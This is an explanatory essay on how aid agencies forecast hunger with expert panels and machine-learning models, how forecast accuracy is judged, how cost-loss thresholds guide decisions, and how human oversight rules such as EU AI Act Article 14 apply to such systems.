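Aid agencies have combined expert judgement with computer models to forecast hunger for decades. Two systems are especially influential. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), founded in 2004, is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations that assesses hunger in about 30 countries. Donors use its findings to direct about $6 billion of aid a year. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia, projects hunger up to eight months ahead.

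### The five-phase scale and the IPC's consensus

Both systems use the same scale, which Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, summarise as follows:

| Phase | Name | What people face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | They can meet their essential needs |
| 2 | Stressed | They have just enough food but cannot afford some other needs |
| 3 | Crisis | Gaps in their food supply, high acute malnutrition, or both |
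| 4 | Emergency | Large gaps, very high acute malnutrition and extra deaths |
| 5 | Famine | Extreme gaps, starvation and very high death rates |

An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20% of its people have reached. If 15% are in Phase 3 and 12% are in Phase 4, then 27% are in Phase 3 or worse but only 12% have reached Phase 4, so the area is in Phase 3. Famine also requires evidence that at least 20% of people face extreme food shortages, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger is killing at least two people in every 10,000 each day (Ferris, 2025, *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*).

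In each country, a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions decides the phases. Hope Michelson and colleagues describe the process in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025). The group meets two to four times a year to study food prices, conflict and household surveys, which ask what people have eaten and how they cope when food runs short. Different survey measures often point to different phases for the same place, and they need interpretation. Eating wild foods is common among well-fed households in some regions and a sign of distress in others. The members follow written protocols and debate in private until they agree on each area's phase and the number of people in each phase. The IPC (2025) projected, for example, that 4.6 million people in Somalia, 24% of the population, would be in Phase 3 or worse from April to June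 2025.

### How FEWS NET builds a projection

FEWS NET's own analysts make its projections and do not need partner organisations to agree to them. They follow the eight steps listed in FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections*. They choose the area and period, classify current conditions, and write down their assumptions about what will happen, such as poor rains or a closed road. They then work out how those events would affect poor households' income and food sources.

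Suppose a herding family can sell a goat for $50 when maize costs $0.50 a kilogram. One goat buys 100 kg of maize. If poor pasture leaves the goat thin and worth only $30, and a closed road raises the price of maize to $0.75, the same goat buys 40 kg. Analysts use calculations like this to classify households and then the whole area. Finally, they identify events that could change the classification.

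The outcome is a single most likely phase, with no probability attached. A projection of Phase 3 could mean the analysts were 45% sure or 90% sure, and that difference matters to a relief agency. The last step partly makes up for this. Under guidance from FEWS NET (2023), analysts report a "risk of Famine" when, for example, a severe drought is moderately likely and could credibly lead to famine, even though they do not expect famine.

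Writing down the assumptions also makes errors easier to trace. In late 2019, FEWS NET's projections for Somalia were among its least accurate because analysts had misjudged the rains. After a long drought, far more rain fell than usual, and flash floods forced people from their homes.

### How often the projections are right

Since the projections have no probabilities, researchers cannot give them a Brier score. They check instead whether the projected phase matches the one that analysts later assign. Seyffer and colleagues did this for districts in Somalia from 2017 to 2025:

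| Compared with the later assessment | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projected phase matched | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projection was not severe enough | 11.6% | 13.6% |

These figures do not show that the IPC is better, because the FEWS NET projections covered four to eight months ahead and most of the IPC's covered two to five. Few errors exceeded one phase. But both systems were right less than half the time when they projected Phase 3 or 4, the phases in which people most need aid. When either system projected Phase 4, the later assessment was more often below Phase 4 than at it. Seyffer and colleagues see this as reasonable caution, since many people can die if an emergency is missed.

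Somalia is unusually hard to forecast. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) covered 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 and found that 78% of the network's near-term projections matched the next assessment. That share was 57% in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan, but about 92% in Uganda, where most places have enough food most of the time.

The evaluation also tested three simple rules. Assuming no change since the last assessment was right 76% of the time, taking the worse of the last two assessments 74%, and repeating the same season of the previous year 67%. FEWS NET was only two percentage points more accurate than the no-change rule, but that rule never warns of a new crisis. The share of new crises predicted is a better test, and on it FEWS NET has done much better than the no-change rule in some places. In farming areas of the Horn of Africa,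 it predicted roughly 25% to 65% of new crises up to three months ahead (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*).

### Why accuracy is hard to judge

An accurate hunger warning can look wrong afterwards because it brought in aid. Michelson remarked in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that if hunger assessments are correct and effective, "they're always wrong". Suppose analysts project Phase 4 for 100 districts, and 70 of them would reach it without aid. If aid keeps 30 of those 70 in Phase 3, an evaluator finds 40 districts in Phase 4 and reports 40% accuracy, although the analysts were right about 70.

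FEWS NET's maps mark areas that would probably be one phase worse without aid, so an evaluator could count those as correct warnings. But each mark is an expert's opinion about what would have happened without aid. An evaluator also can't tell from the raw numbers alone whether a projection was accurate. In Somalia, 4.6 million people were projected to be in Phase 3 or worse for April to June 2025, and the IPC then estimated 3.4 million for July to September. The projection may have been too high, aid may have helped, or the change of season may explain the difference.

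The later assessment is also expert judgement, usually from the same organisation. Analysts who are reluctant to abandon their earlier view will make their projections look more accurate than they were. The IPC often uses FEWS NET's work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Evidence also suggests that the assessments themselves are too low, although many people who use IPC figures suspect that working groups inflate them to attract money. Michelson and colleagues examined nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries. Unusually many areas had just under 20% of their people in Phase 3 or worse, and fewer than expected had 20% or slightly more. Nothing about hunger changes at exactly 20%, so the most likely explanation is that groups chose the lower classification when in doubt. By averaging the survey measures that the groups had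 used, the researchers estimated that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. The official assessments counted 226.9 million, more than a fifth fewer.

The average of several conflicting surveys may also be wrong, and working groups consider local facts that the surveys lack. The gap of 66 million is therefore less certain than the clustering below 20%. Still, it suggests another explanation for the results from Somalia, where some projections may have looked too severe because the later assessments were too mild. Nobody has tested this.

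### What machine learning adds

Researchers have tested statistical models on food crises more than AI forecasters. Busker and colleagues trained one on more than 20 data sets for Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia, including rainfall, soil moisture, maize prices, conflict and FEWS NET's earlier classifications. It combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on data from 2009 to 2019 and tested its forecasts, made up to 12 months ahead, on data from 2019 to 2022.

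The model tracked the general rise and fall of hunger well for about three months ahead, but it was much worse at predicting new crises. Up to three months ahead, it predicted about 20% of 96 new crises in herding areas, 20% to 50% of 22 in areas that mix herding and farming, and none of 35 in crop-farming areas. FEWS NET did about as well in the first two kinds of area and clearly better in crop-farming areas, perhaps because the model had no reliable data on harvests. The test was strict because it counted a warning as wrong if the crisis began later than forecast.

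The model raised false alarms in about 5% of the herding-area cases where no crisis began, a lower rate than FEWS NET's. But false alarms can outnumber correct ones when crises are rare. If new crises began in 100 of 1,000 cases, a model that caught 20% of them and had this false alarm rate would give 20 correct alarms and 45 false ones.

The model's worst failure was in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where war broke out in November 2020, three months before the food crisis appeared in FEWS NET's assessments. The model had the conflict data but still greatly underestimated the hunger that followed, probably because its training data contained no conflict of that size. An analyst can see that an army blocking the roads will stop food from arriving, even without a similar war to compare it with.

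The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has built a model with much wider coverage. According to the Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* (2026), the latest version covers 52 countries, and its developers tested it on 2025 after training it on the three previous years. Three months ahead, it identified 87.4% of cases in Phase 3 or worse (its sensitivity), and about 70% of its alarms were correct (its precision). For current conditions, the figures were 92.9% and 61%. The developers combine the two in a score that gives more weight to sensitivity:

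F₂ = 5 × precision × sensitivity / (4 × precision + sensitivity)

Both sets of figures give about 0.83 to 0.84, although nearly four in ten alarms about current conditions were false, compared with three in ten at three months. A relief agency with little money might not consider those results equally good.

The sensitivity of 87.4% is not comparable with the 20% that Busker and colleagues report for herding areas, because the 87.4% includes places that were already in crisis. A rule that always predicts no change would identify many of those places too. To show that the model gives early warning, IFPRI would need to report its results for new crises separately.

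IFPRI's Yanyan Liu, who leads the work, presents the model as a complement to the IPC and FEWS NET. She said in CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* that it could fill gaps in conflict areas "where we cannot send people to go". In 2025, one in three people in crisis-affected areas lived outside official monitoring, according to the World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*. But a model's accuracy is least certain where it would be most useful, because developers can test it only where someone has assessed hunger, and a besieged town may differ greatly from the towns that surveyors could reach.

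### Expert oversight and the case for automation

FEWS NET staff often illustrate the need for local knowledge by describing an experiment in which they used satellite images and trained models to track herds in East Africa. As Button (2026) recounts in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, the satellites took pictures at noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so the analysts saw no animals. Anyone who took the images at face value might have concluded that the herds had died.

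The images caused the mistake, and a person who did not know the region would have made it too. Once somebody has explained the problem, developers can use images from another time of day. The example is therefore a good reason to have people with local knowledge check new data sources, but a weaker reason to have them make every forecast.

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security early warning systems* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Food*, makes the most prominent case for oversight. It recommends using AI selectively, alongside experts and under clear rules. WorldPop's *Experts call for "human-in-the-loop" AI to safeguard global food security* explains that AI should help analysts and should not issue forecasts that nobody has reviewed. It also calls for developers to number each version of a model and for independent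 auditors to approve it. One reason for this caution is that data from war zones are sparse and armed groups sometimes falsify them. The article also supports some uses, such as having language models digitise agricultural reports, which saves hours of work.

Several of the paper's authors work for FEWS NET and have an interest in keeping analysts employed, but Liu is also an author, so at least one leading model-builder shares the view. The argument's weak point is that human review can also make forecasts worse, and no published test has shown how often analysts improve a model's famine forecast by changing it.

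Supporters of more automation argue that it would be cheaper and faster. Household surveys are expensive and infrequent, and analysts can't always carry them out. FEWS NET publishes its full outlooks three times a year. Busker and colleagues note that conflict data arrive weekly and food prices every two weeks, so a model could update its forecasts far more often at little extra cost.

FEWS NET lost its funding in January 2025, when the US Agency for International Development closed, and was offline until June. Dave English, an engineer at FEWS NET, told Ferris that governments and agencies now ask, "Why don't you just use AI for everything?" Some agencies switched to the IPC's projections during the outage. In parts of Somalia, FEWS NET had projected Phase 4 or 5 for 20% to 30% of months, while the IPC had done so for 10% or fewer. Agencies that kept the same rule for releasing aid after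 switching would therefore have released it much less often there. An agency that replaced either system with a model would have to reset its thresholds for the same reason.

Some developers already say their models outperform the existing systems. PreventionWeb describes one that uses news reports to predict IPC phases in 37 countries up to a year ahead, with "46% higher accuracy". That can't refer to simple accuracy, on which FEWS NET scored 78%, because a score 46% higher would exceed 100%. Before relying on such a figure, an agency should ask how the developers measured accuracy and how many new crises the model predicted.

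### What happens when the field data stop

Busker and colleagues' model is trained on classifications by FEWS NET's experts, and the latest classification is also one of its most important inputs, especially for forecasts a few months ahead. The model's ability to predict new crises drops sharply at four months ahead, probably because the previous classification is no longer available to it. If the experts stopped work, the latest classification would soon be out of date for every forecast, and developers would have no new ones to retrain the model or check whether it was still accurate.

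A model trained on expert classifications may reproduce the experts' errors. If working groups tend to put doubtful areas just under the 20% threshold, a model that matches their decisions perfectly will also undercount hungry people.

A study from Kenya gives the best evidence of how a break in field data can affect forecasts, though it used direct measurements instead of expert classifications. Every month, the country's drought authority measures the upper arms of young children to find those who are dangerously thin. *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 3.6 million of these measurements, along with weather, price and conflict data, to forecast which small districts would have more than 15% of children acutely malnourished. Over the whole period, the full model predicted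 40% of these emergencies three months ahead, compared with 29% for a version without past measurements.

In 2016 the authority moved its survey sites. The table shows the share of emergencies that the full model caught before and after the move.

| Period | One month ahead | Three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 to December 2009 | 77% | 68% |
| January 2010 to June 2016 | 30% | 16% |
| July 2016 to July 2018, after the move | 22% | 3% |
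| After July 2018 | 89% | 77% |

The model had already become less accurate before the move, when emergencies were rarer and harder to predict. Afterwards it was nearly useless at three months, and it took two years to recover. The new sites may have produced unreliable data at first. But a severe drought at about the same time brought an unprecedented amount of aid, which the model could not take into account, so the study can't show how much of the failure the move caused. Either explanation should worry an agency that plans to cut its field staff, because those staff would be the people to notice faulty measurements or a surge of aid.

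Models can sometimes work with less field data. *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning* reports that models using only satellite data beat simple averages of past figures. These models did not need clinic records for each new forecast, but the researchers still needed them for training and testing.

Kenya has since combined its model with expert discussion. ILRI's *Machine learning forecasts of child malnutrition* (April 2026) reports that the drought authority now runs the forecasts itself and updates them every month. Officials, UN agencies and charities use them when they meet to analyse food security. It is too early to know whether this has improved their decisions, but the arrangement maintains the monthly measurements the model depends on.

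### A proposed division of labour

The division of labour below is the author's inference from this evidence, and no agency has tested it as a whole.

| Task | Machine learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Field data | Flags sites whose figures stop or jump | Measure children and record prices at the same sites every month |
| Stable areas | Updates the forecast monthly, beside a no-change forecast | Review a random sample |
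| War, new kinds of shock, and farming areas without harvest data | Provides a second opinion | Make their own projection before seeing the model's |
| Areas that surveyors cannot reach | Gives an estimate, labelled as the model's alone | Telephone contacts, interview people who have fled, and survey the area when it reopens |
| Possible Phase 4 or 5 | Searches for evidence against the proposed phase | Decide the classification |

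Savings should come from spending less analyst time on places like Uganda, where conditions rarely change, not from measuring fewer children. If survey sites have to move, staff should run the old and new ones side by side for several months so developers can tell changes in hunger from changes caused by the move.

The random sample is meant to catch crises that the model missed. Without it, the model would also learn from records that overstated its accuracy. For the same reason, people assessing an area in the sample should not see the earlier projection until they have finished.

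Analysts should also give a probability for each phase and state how much aid they expect to arrive. An evaluator could then score the forecasts properly and tell whether a mistake was about hunger or about aid. Analysts who change the model's figure should follow the same override rule as other forecasters. After a few years, an agency would know where its analysts improve on the model and could send them to those areas first.

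## From forecast to decision: thresholds, explanation and responsibility

Even a perfectly accurate probability is not enough to decide what a government should do, because that also depends on the downsides of acting and how much harm it would prevent. Somebody also has to explain the forecast to the people who decide, and somebody has to take responsibility for the result.

### The cost-loss rule

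Suppose that acting early costs C whether or not disaster strikes, and averts a loss of L if it does. If the probability of disaster is p, a government that acts pays C, while one that does nothing loses pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, which is the same as

p > C / L

Weather forecasters have long used this rule. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, uses it to show how probabilities can guide yes-or-no decisions. L includes only the harm that the action would avert. If a failed harvest would cause $100 million in damage and an early food shipment would prevent $60 million of it, L is $60 million.

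If the shipment costs 10 million, the threshold is 10/60, or 16.7%. When the forecast is just above this, the harvest will be fine about five times in six, and the shipment will look wasteful each time. Ministers should know this in advance, or they may conclude after a few needless shipments that the forecasts are bad.

Now suppose that the AI forecasts a 12% chance of a failed harvest and the experts forecast 22%.

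| Forecast used | Probability | Average gain from shipping (millions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 12% | −2.8 | Do not ship |
| Log-odds average | 16.4% | −0.2 | Do not ship |
| Simple average | 17% | +0.2 | Ship |
| Experts alone | 22% | +3.2 | Ship |

The food goes out only if the experts get at least 47% of the weight in a weighted average. Even choosing between two kinds of equal-weight average changes the decision. An agency should therefore settle its rule for combining forecasts before anyone sees them. Otherwise, an official who wants a particular outcome can pick the average that produces it.

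The gain or loss at either average is small, so it matters more whether the AI or the experts are right. If each is equally likely to be right, a government that knew which was right would ship only when the experts were, gaining 3.2 million half the time, or 1.6 million on average. Shipping without knowing gains 0.2 million on average, so a crop survey that settled the question in time would be worth up to 1.4 million.

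The government could also wait for a later forecast, an option that *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) adds to the cost-loss model. Suppose that next month's forecast has a one in four chance of being 50% and will otherwise be 6%, and that shipping then would cost 15 million. If the government waits and ships only if the forecast is 50%, its average cost, including losses, is about 6.5 million, compared with 10 million for shipping now. But if late food averts only half as much harm, waiting costs 10.2 million on average, slightly more than shipping now.

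The same costs can be used to score past decisions. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the average cost over N cases as

(hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) / N

Suppose harvests failed in 5 of 30 past cases, and the forecasts led to 15 shipments, 4 of them before a failure. With 11 false alarms and one miss, the average cost is (15 × 10 + 60)/30 = 7 million per case. Always shipping and never shipping would each have cost 10 million per case. CAWCR notes that forecasts are most valuable to users whose threshold equals the base rate, as it does here. These users have no good fixed policy to use instead. Average cost can also rank forecasters differently from the Brier score, which rewards someone for correctly raising a forecast from 60% to 90% even though the government would have shipped either way.

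### Which inputs are value choices

Economists can estimate the price of trucks and grain, but L also depends on which harms the government counts and how much weight it gives them. Suppose the 60 million covers only emergency spending, and the shipment would also save 100 lives if the harvest failed. A government that values each life at 1 million dollars would raise L to 160 million, and the threshold would fall to about 6%. Both forecasts are well above that, so the disagreement between the AI and the experts would no longer affect the decision.

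The cost can also involve a value choice, as in the cholera example if the 10 million comes from a vaccination programme in another region.

*Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, a paper on early warning of financial crises, treats the threshold as a measure of how willing policymakers are to risk a false alarm rather than miss a crisis. Analysts often choose the threshold that would have worked best on past data, but that threshold shifts as new data arrive. The paper reports that setting the threshold in advance, from policymakers' preferences alone, worked about as well or better on new cases.

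If ministers set the threshold for action, analysts should not build their own caution into the forecast. An analyst who is afraid of missing a famine might estimate the risk at 12% but report 20%. If the minister has already chosen a low threshold for the same reason, the government counts that fear twice and acts more often than anyone intended.

Public warnings add a complication, because people may ignore them. In Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, the share of people who act on a warning depends on how many false alarms they have seen. If a fraction q responds, the average cost when a warning goes out is

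qC + (1 − q)pL

If q were constant, the threshold would still be C/L, although each warning would do less good. But if false alarms lower q, each false alarm makes the next warning less effective, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. The problem is smaller for a ministry that ships the food itself.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires a single figure for L, the loss averted, and often nobody has one. If the shipment might avert a loss of between 20 million and 200 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 5%. Estimating L also means forecasting what the shipment would change, and nobody has tested such causal forecasts well.

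Minimising average losses is not always the right aim. In a 2025 paper on early warning, Stephenson derived formulas for how much total losses vary as well as for their average. A small country that could survive many needless shipments but not one famine may reasonably act at a probability below the threshold that minimises average losses.

A more basic problem is that the forecasters may have ruled out what is about to happen. Silberzahn (2026), in *Resolving uncertainty with AI, or the scientist illusion of management*, gives the example of 1962, when, by his account, the CIA had plenty of observations but refused almost until the last minute to consider that the Soviet Union would build missile bases in Cuba. He concludes that AI is no help when people's basic assumptions are wrong. That seems too strong, because analysts can ask an AI to make the best case for something they have dismissed,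 although they still have to take the answer seriously.

One way to act under deep uncertainty is to look for a cheaper first step. If hiring trucks and storage now costs 1 million and would avert at least 10 million of the loss, the threshold for doing so is at most 10%. The 12% and 22% forecasts both exceed that, so the government can begin without deciding which is right.

### What decision-makers need beyond the number

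Robert de Neufville argues in Telling the Future that the probability of a single outcome is more useful to researchers who study accuracy than to decision-makers. They also need to know why the event is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. Asking a panel of people each follow-up question is often too slow and expensive, and de Neufville thinks AI could make it practical. AI's answers about alternatives would still be untested conditional forecasts.

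A one-page brief can hold most of this. The invented example below continues the harvest case.

| Part of the brief | Content | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | AI 12%; experts 15%, 22% and 29%; pooled 17% | AI version 3.1 and three named agronomists, separately, on 2 May |
| Causes | Weak early rains; seed shortage in two districts | AI, from rainfall records; district officer, by telephone |
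| Reason for the disagreement | The AI's past cases include irrigated districts, which the experts left out | Analyst, after reading both explanations |
| Sign that would change the forecast | Under 80 mm of rain by 1 June would raise it to about 35% | Agronomists |
| Threshold | 16.7% counting money only; about 6% if each life counts as 1 million | Treasury for the costs; minister for the value of a life |

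The separate forecasts belong in the brief because very different sets of forecasts can have the same average. Forecasts of 1% and 33% also average 17%, but finding out which is right would be worth up to 4.7 million instead of 1.4 million. The last column helps a reader spot double counting, for example when the AI and an expert both relied on the same officer's report.

### How officials read AI-assisted analysis

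The closest study of how officials respond to such material is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), conducted for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The study began with interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. In a later exercise, 16 senior officials received assessments that supposedly drew on an AI system and responded to a fictional threat to an election.

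The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more than they usually scrutinise other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Most would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. They wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left some of the others out. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

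Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend briefing in layers. The main text should be clear to someone with no technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request and a short expert briefing before important meetings. They also advise against labelling every minor use of AI. One interviewee warned that too much detail about a tool could lead readers to give it extra weight.

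The study shows what officials said they needed, but not whether the AI label made their decisions better or worse, because no group received the same assessments without it. The officials also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The exercise took place in January 2024, and officials who now use AI every day may be less wary. There is little newer evidence, and *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US national laboratory PNNL, found that it is still unclear how even professional analysts use the uncertainty figures that AI models give them.

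Another recommendation is that analysts condense an AI's technical measures into one confidence rating, which would help them choose from a standard list of phrases for probability. This keeps reports short, but if one phrase covers everything from 10% to 20%, a minister with a threshold of 16.7% can't tell whether to act, so the brief should give the number as well.

### Human sign-off and Green's objection

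Many governments require a person to approve what an algorithm recommends. This makes sense because citizens can question a minister and vote the government out, which they cannot do with a model. A person may also have information the system lacks, and choosing a threshold involves values. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) argues on similar grounds that AI should support policymakers' ethical and social judgement without replacing it.

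The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight of government algorithms often does harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, but then rely on the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

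The second objection follows from the first. If the check does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person who approved them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use it.

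Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and to give evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

His evidence mostly concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether a judge should release a defendant. A government makes far fewer decisions about famine or war, and can spend days on each. People can also contribute in the right conditions, as the endoscopists working with an AI did. But the objection fully applies to routine forecasts. An officer who has to approve 200 forecasts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is not enough to open the sources.

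Green's argument is also stronger against asking people to approve forecasts than against asking them to approve actions. An analyst who signs to confirm that a forecast is accurate may be certifying something they cannot check. A minister who signs an order to ship food is taking responsibility for a choice between harms, and does not need to forecast better than the AI to do that. But the minister may treat the forecast as the decision. Silberzahn warns that people are tempted to rely on a model's recommendation even if circumstances have changed.

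### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

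Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since warnings did not stop the workers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study from following wrong verdicts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. The division matters because the organisation using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how long they have. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also says that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

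None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

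Most policy forecasting will probably never fall under Article 14. Stand-alone systems are high-risk only if their intended purpose is on a fixed list, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive. Forecasts of famine, war or economic growth for a whole country do not appear to be on it. The Commission's examples for migration show where it draws the line:

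| Use of the AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Anticipating migration flows from aggregate data | No |
| Flagging everyone on one flight for the same health test | No |
| Ranking visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying | Yes |
| Calculating overstay rates by route, which other software then uses to flag named travellers | Yes |

The examples in the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* imply that a forecast can become part of a high-risk system if an agency uses it to select individuals. A regional hunger forecast would not be on the list of high-risk uses, but a system that used it to decide which families qualify for public assistance probably would be. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

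The guidelines are a draft and do not bind anyone. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the list leaves out forecasting tools that authorities use to predict and curtail migration. This is a serious gap because a government that closes a border in response to a forecast can harm thousands of people, even if the system never assessed any of them individually.

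### Government guidance and use

Official guidance on oversight is mostly about the same individual decisions. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, covers how to carry out Article 14. Canada's directive on automated decisions, which Green reviewed, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of AI could have a high impact. Neither was written for an agency that wants to combine an AI's famine forecast with one from its own experts.

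Governments already buy such forecasts. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, but does not mention which decisions Mantic's work informed. Hurricane forecasting in the United States and malnutrition forecasting in Kenya are much better documented, because the agencies there have published how they use AI output.

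An agency outside the Act can still apply Green's main idea by recording who is responsible for what:

| Person | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Supplier of the AI | Reporting known faults and every change of version |
| Head of the agency | Evidence that the AI is accurate enough for this kind of question, and that reviewers have the time and means to check it |
| Analyst | The facts and sources they checked, and any override |
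| Minister | The threshold and the decision |

If the AI then uses last year's harvest figure and a reviewer with two minutes per forecast misses the error, anyone reading the record can trace it to the head of the agency, who set the workload, as well as to the reviewer.
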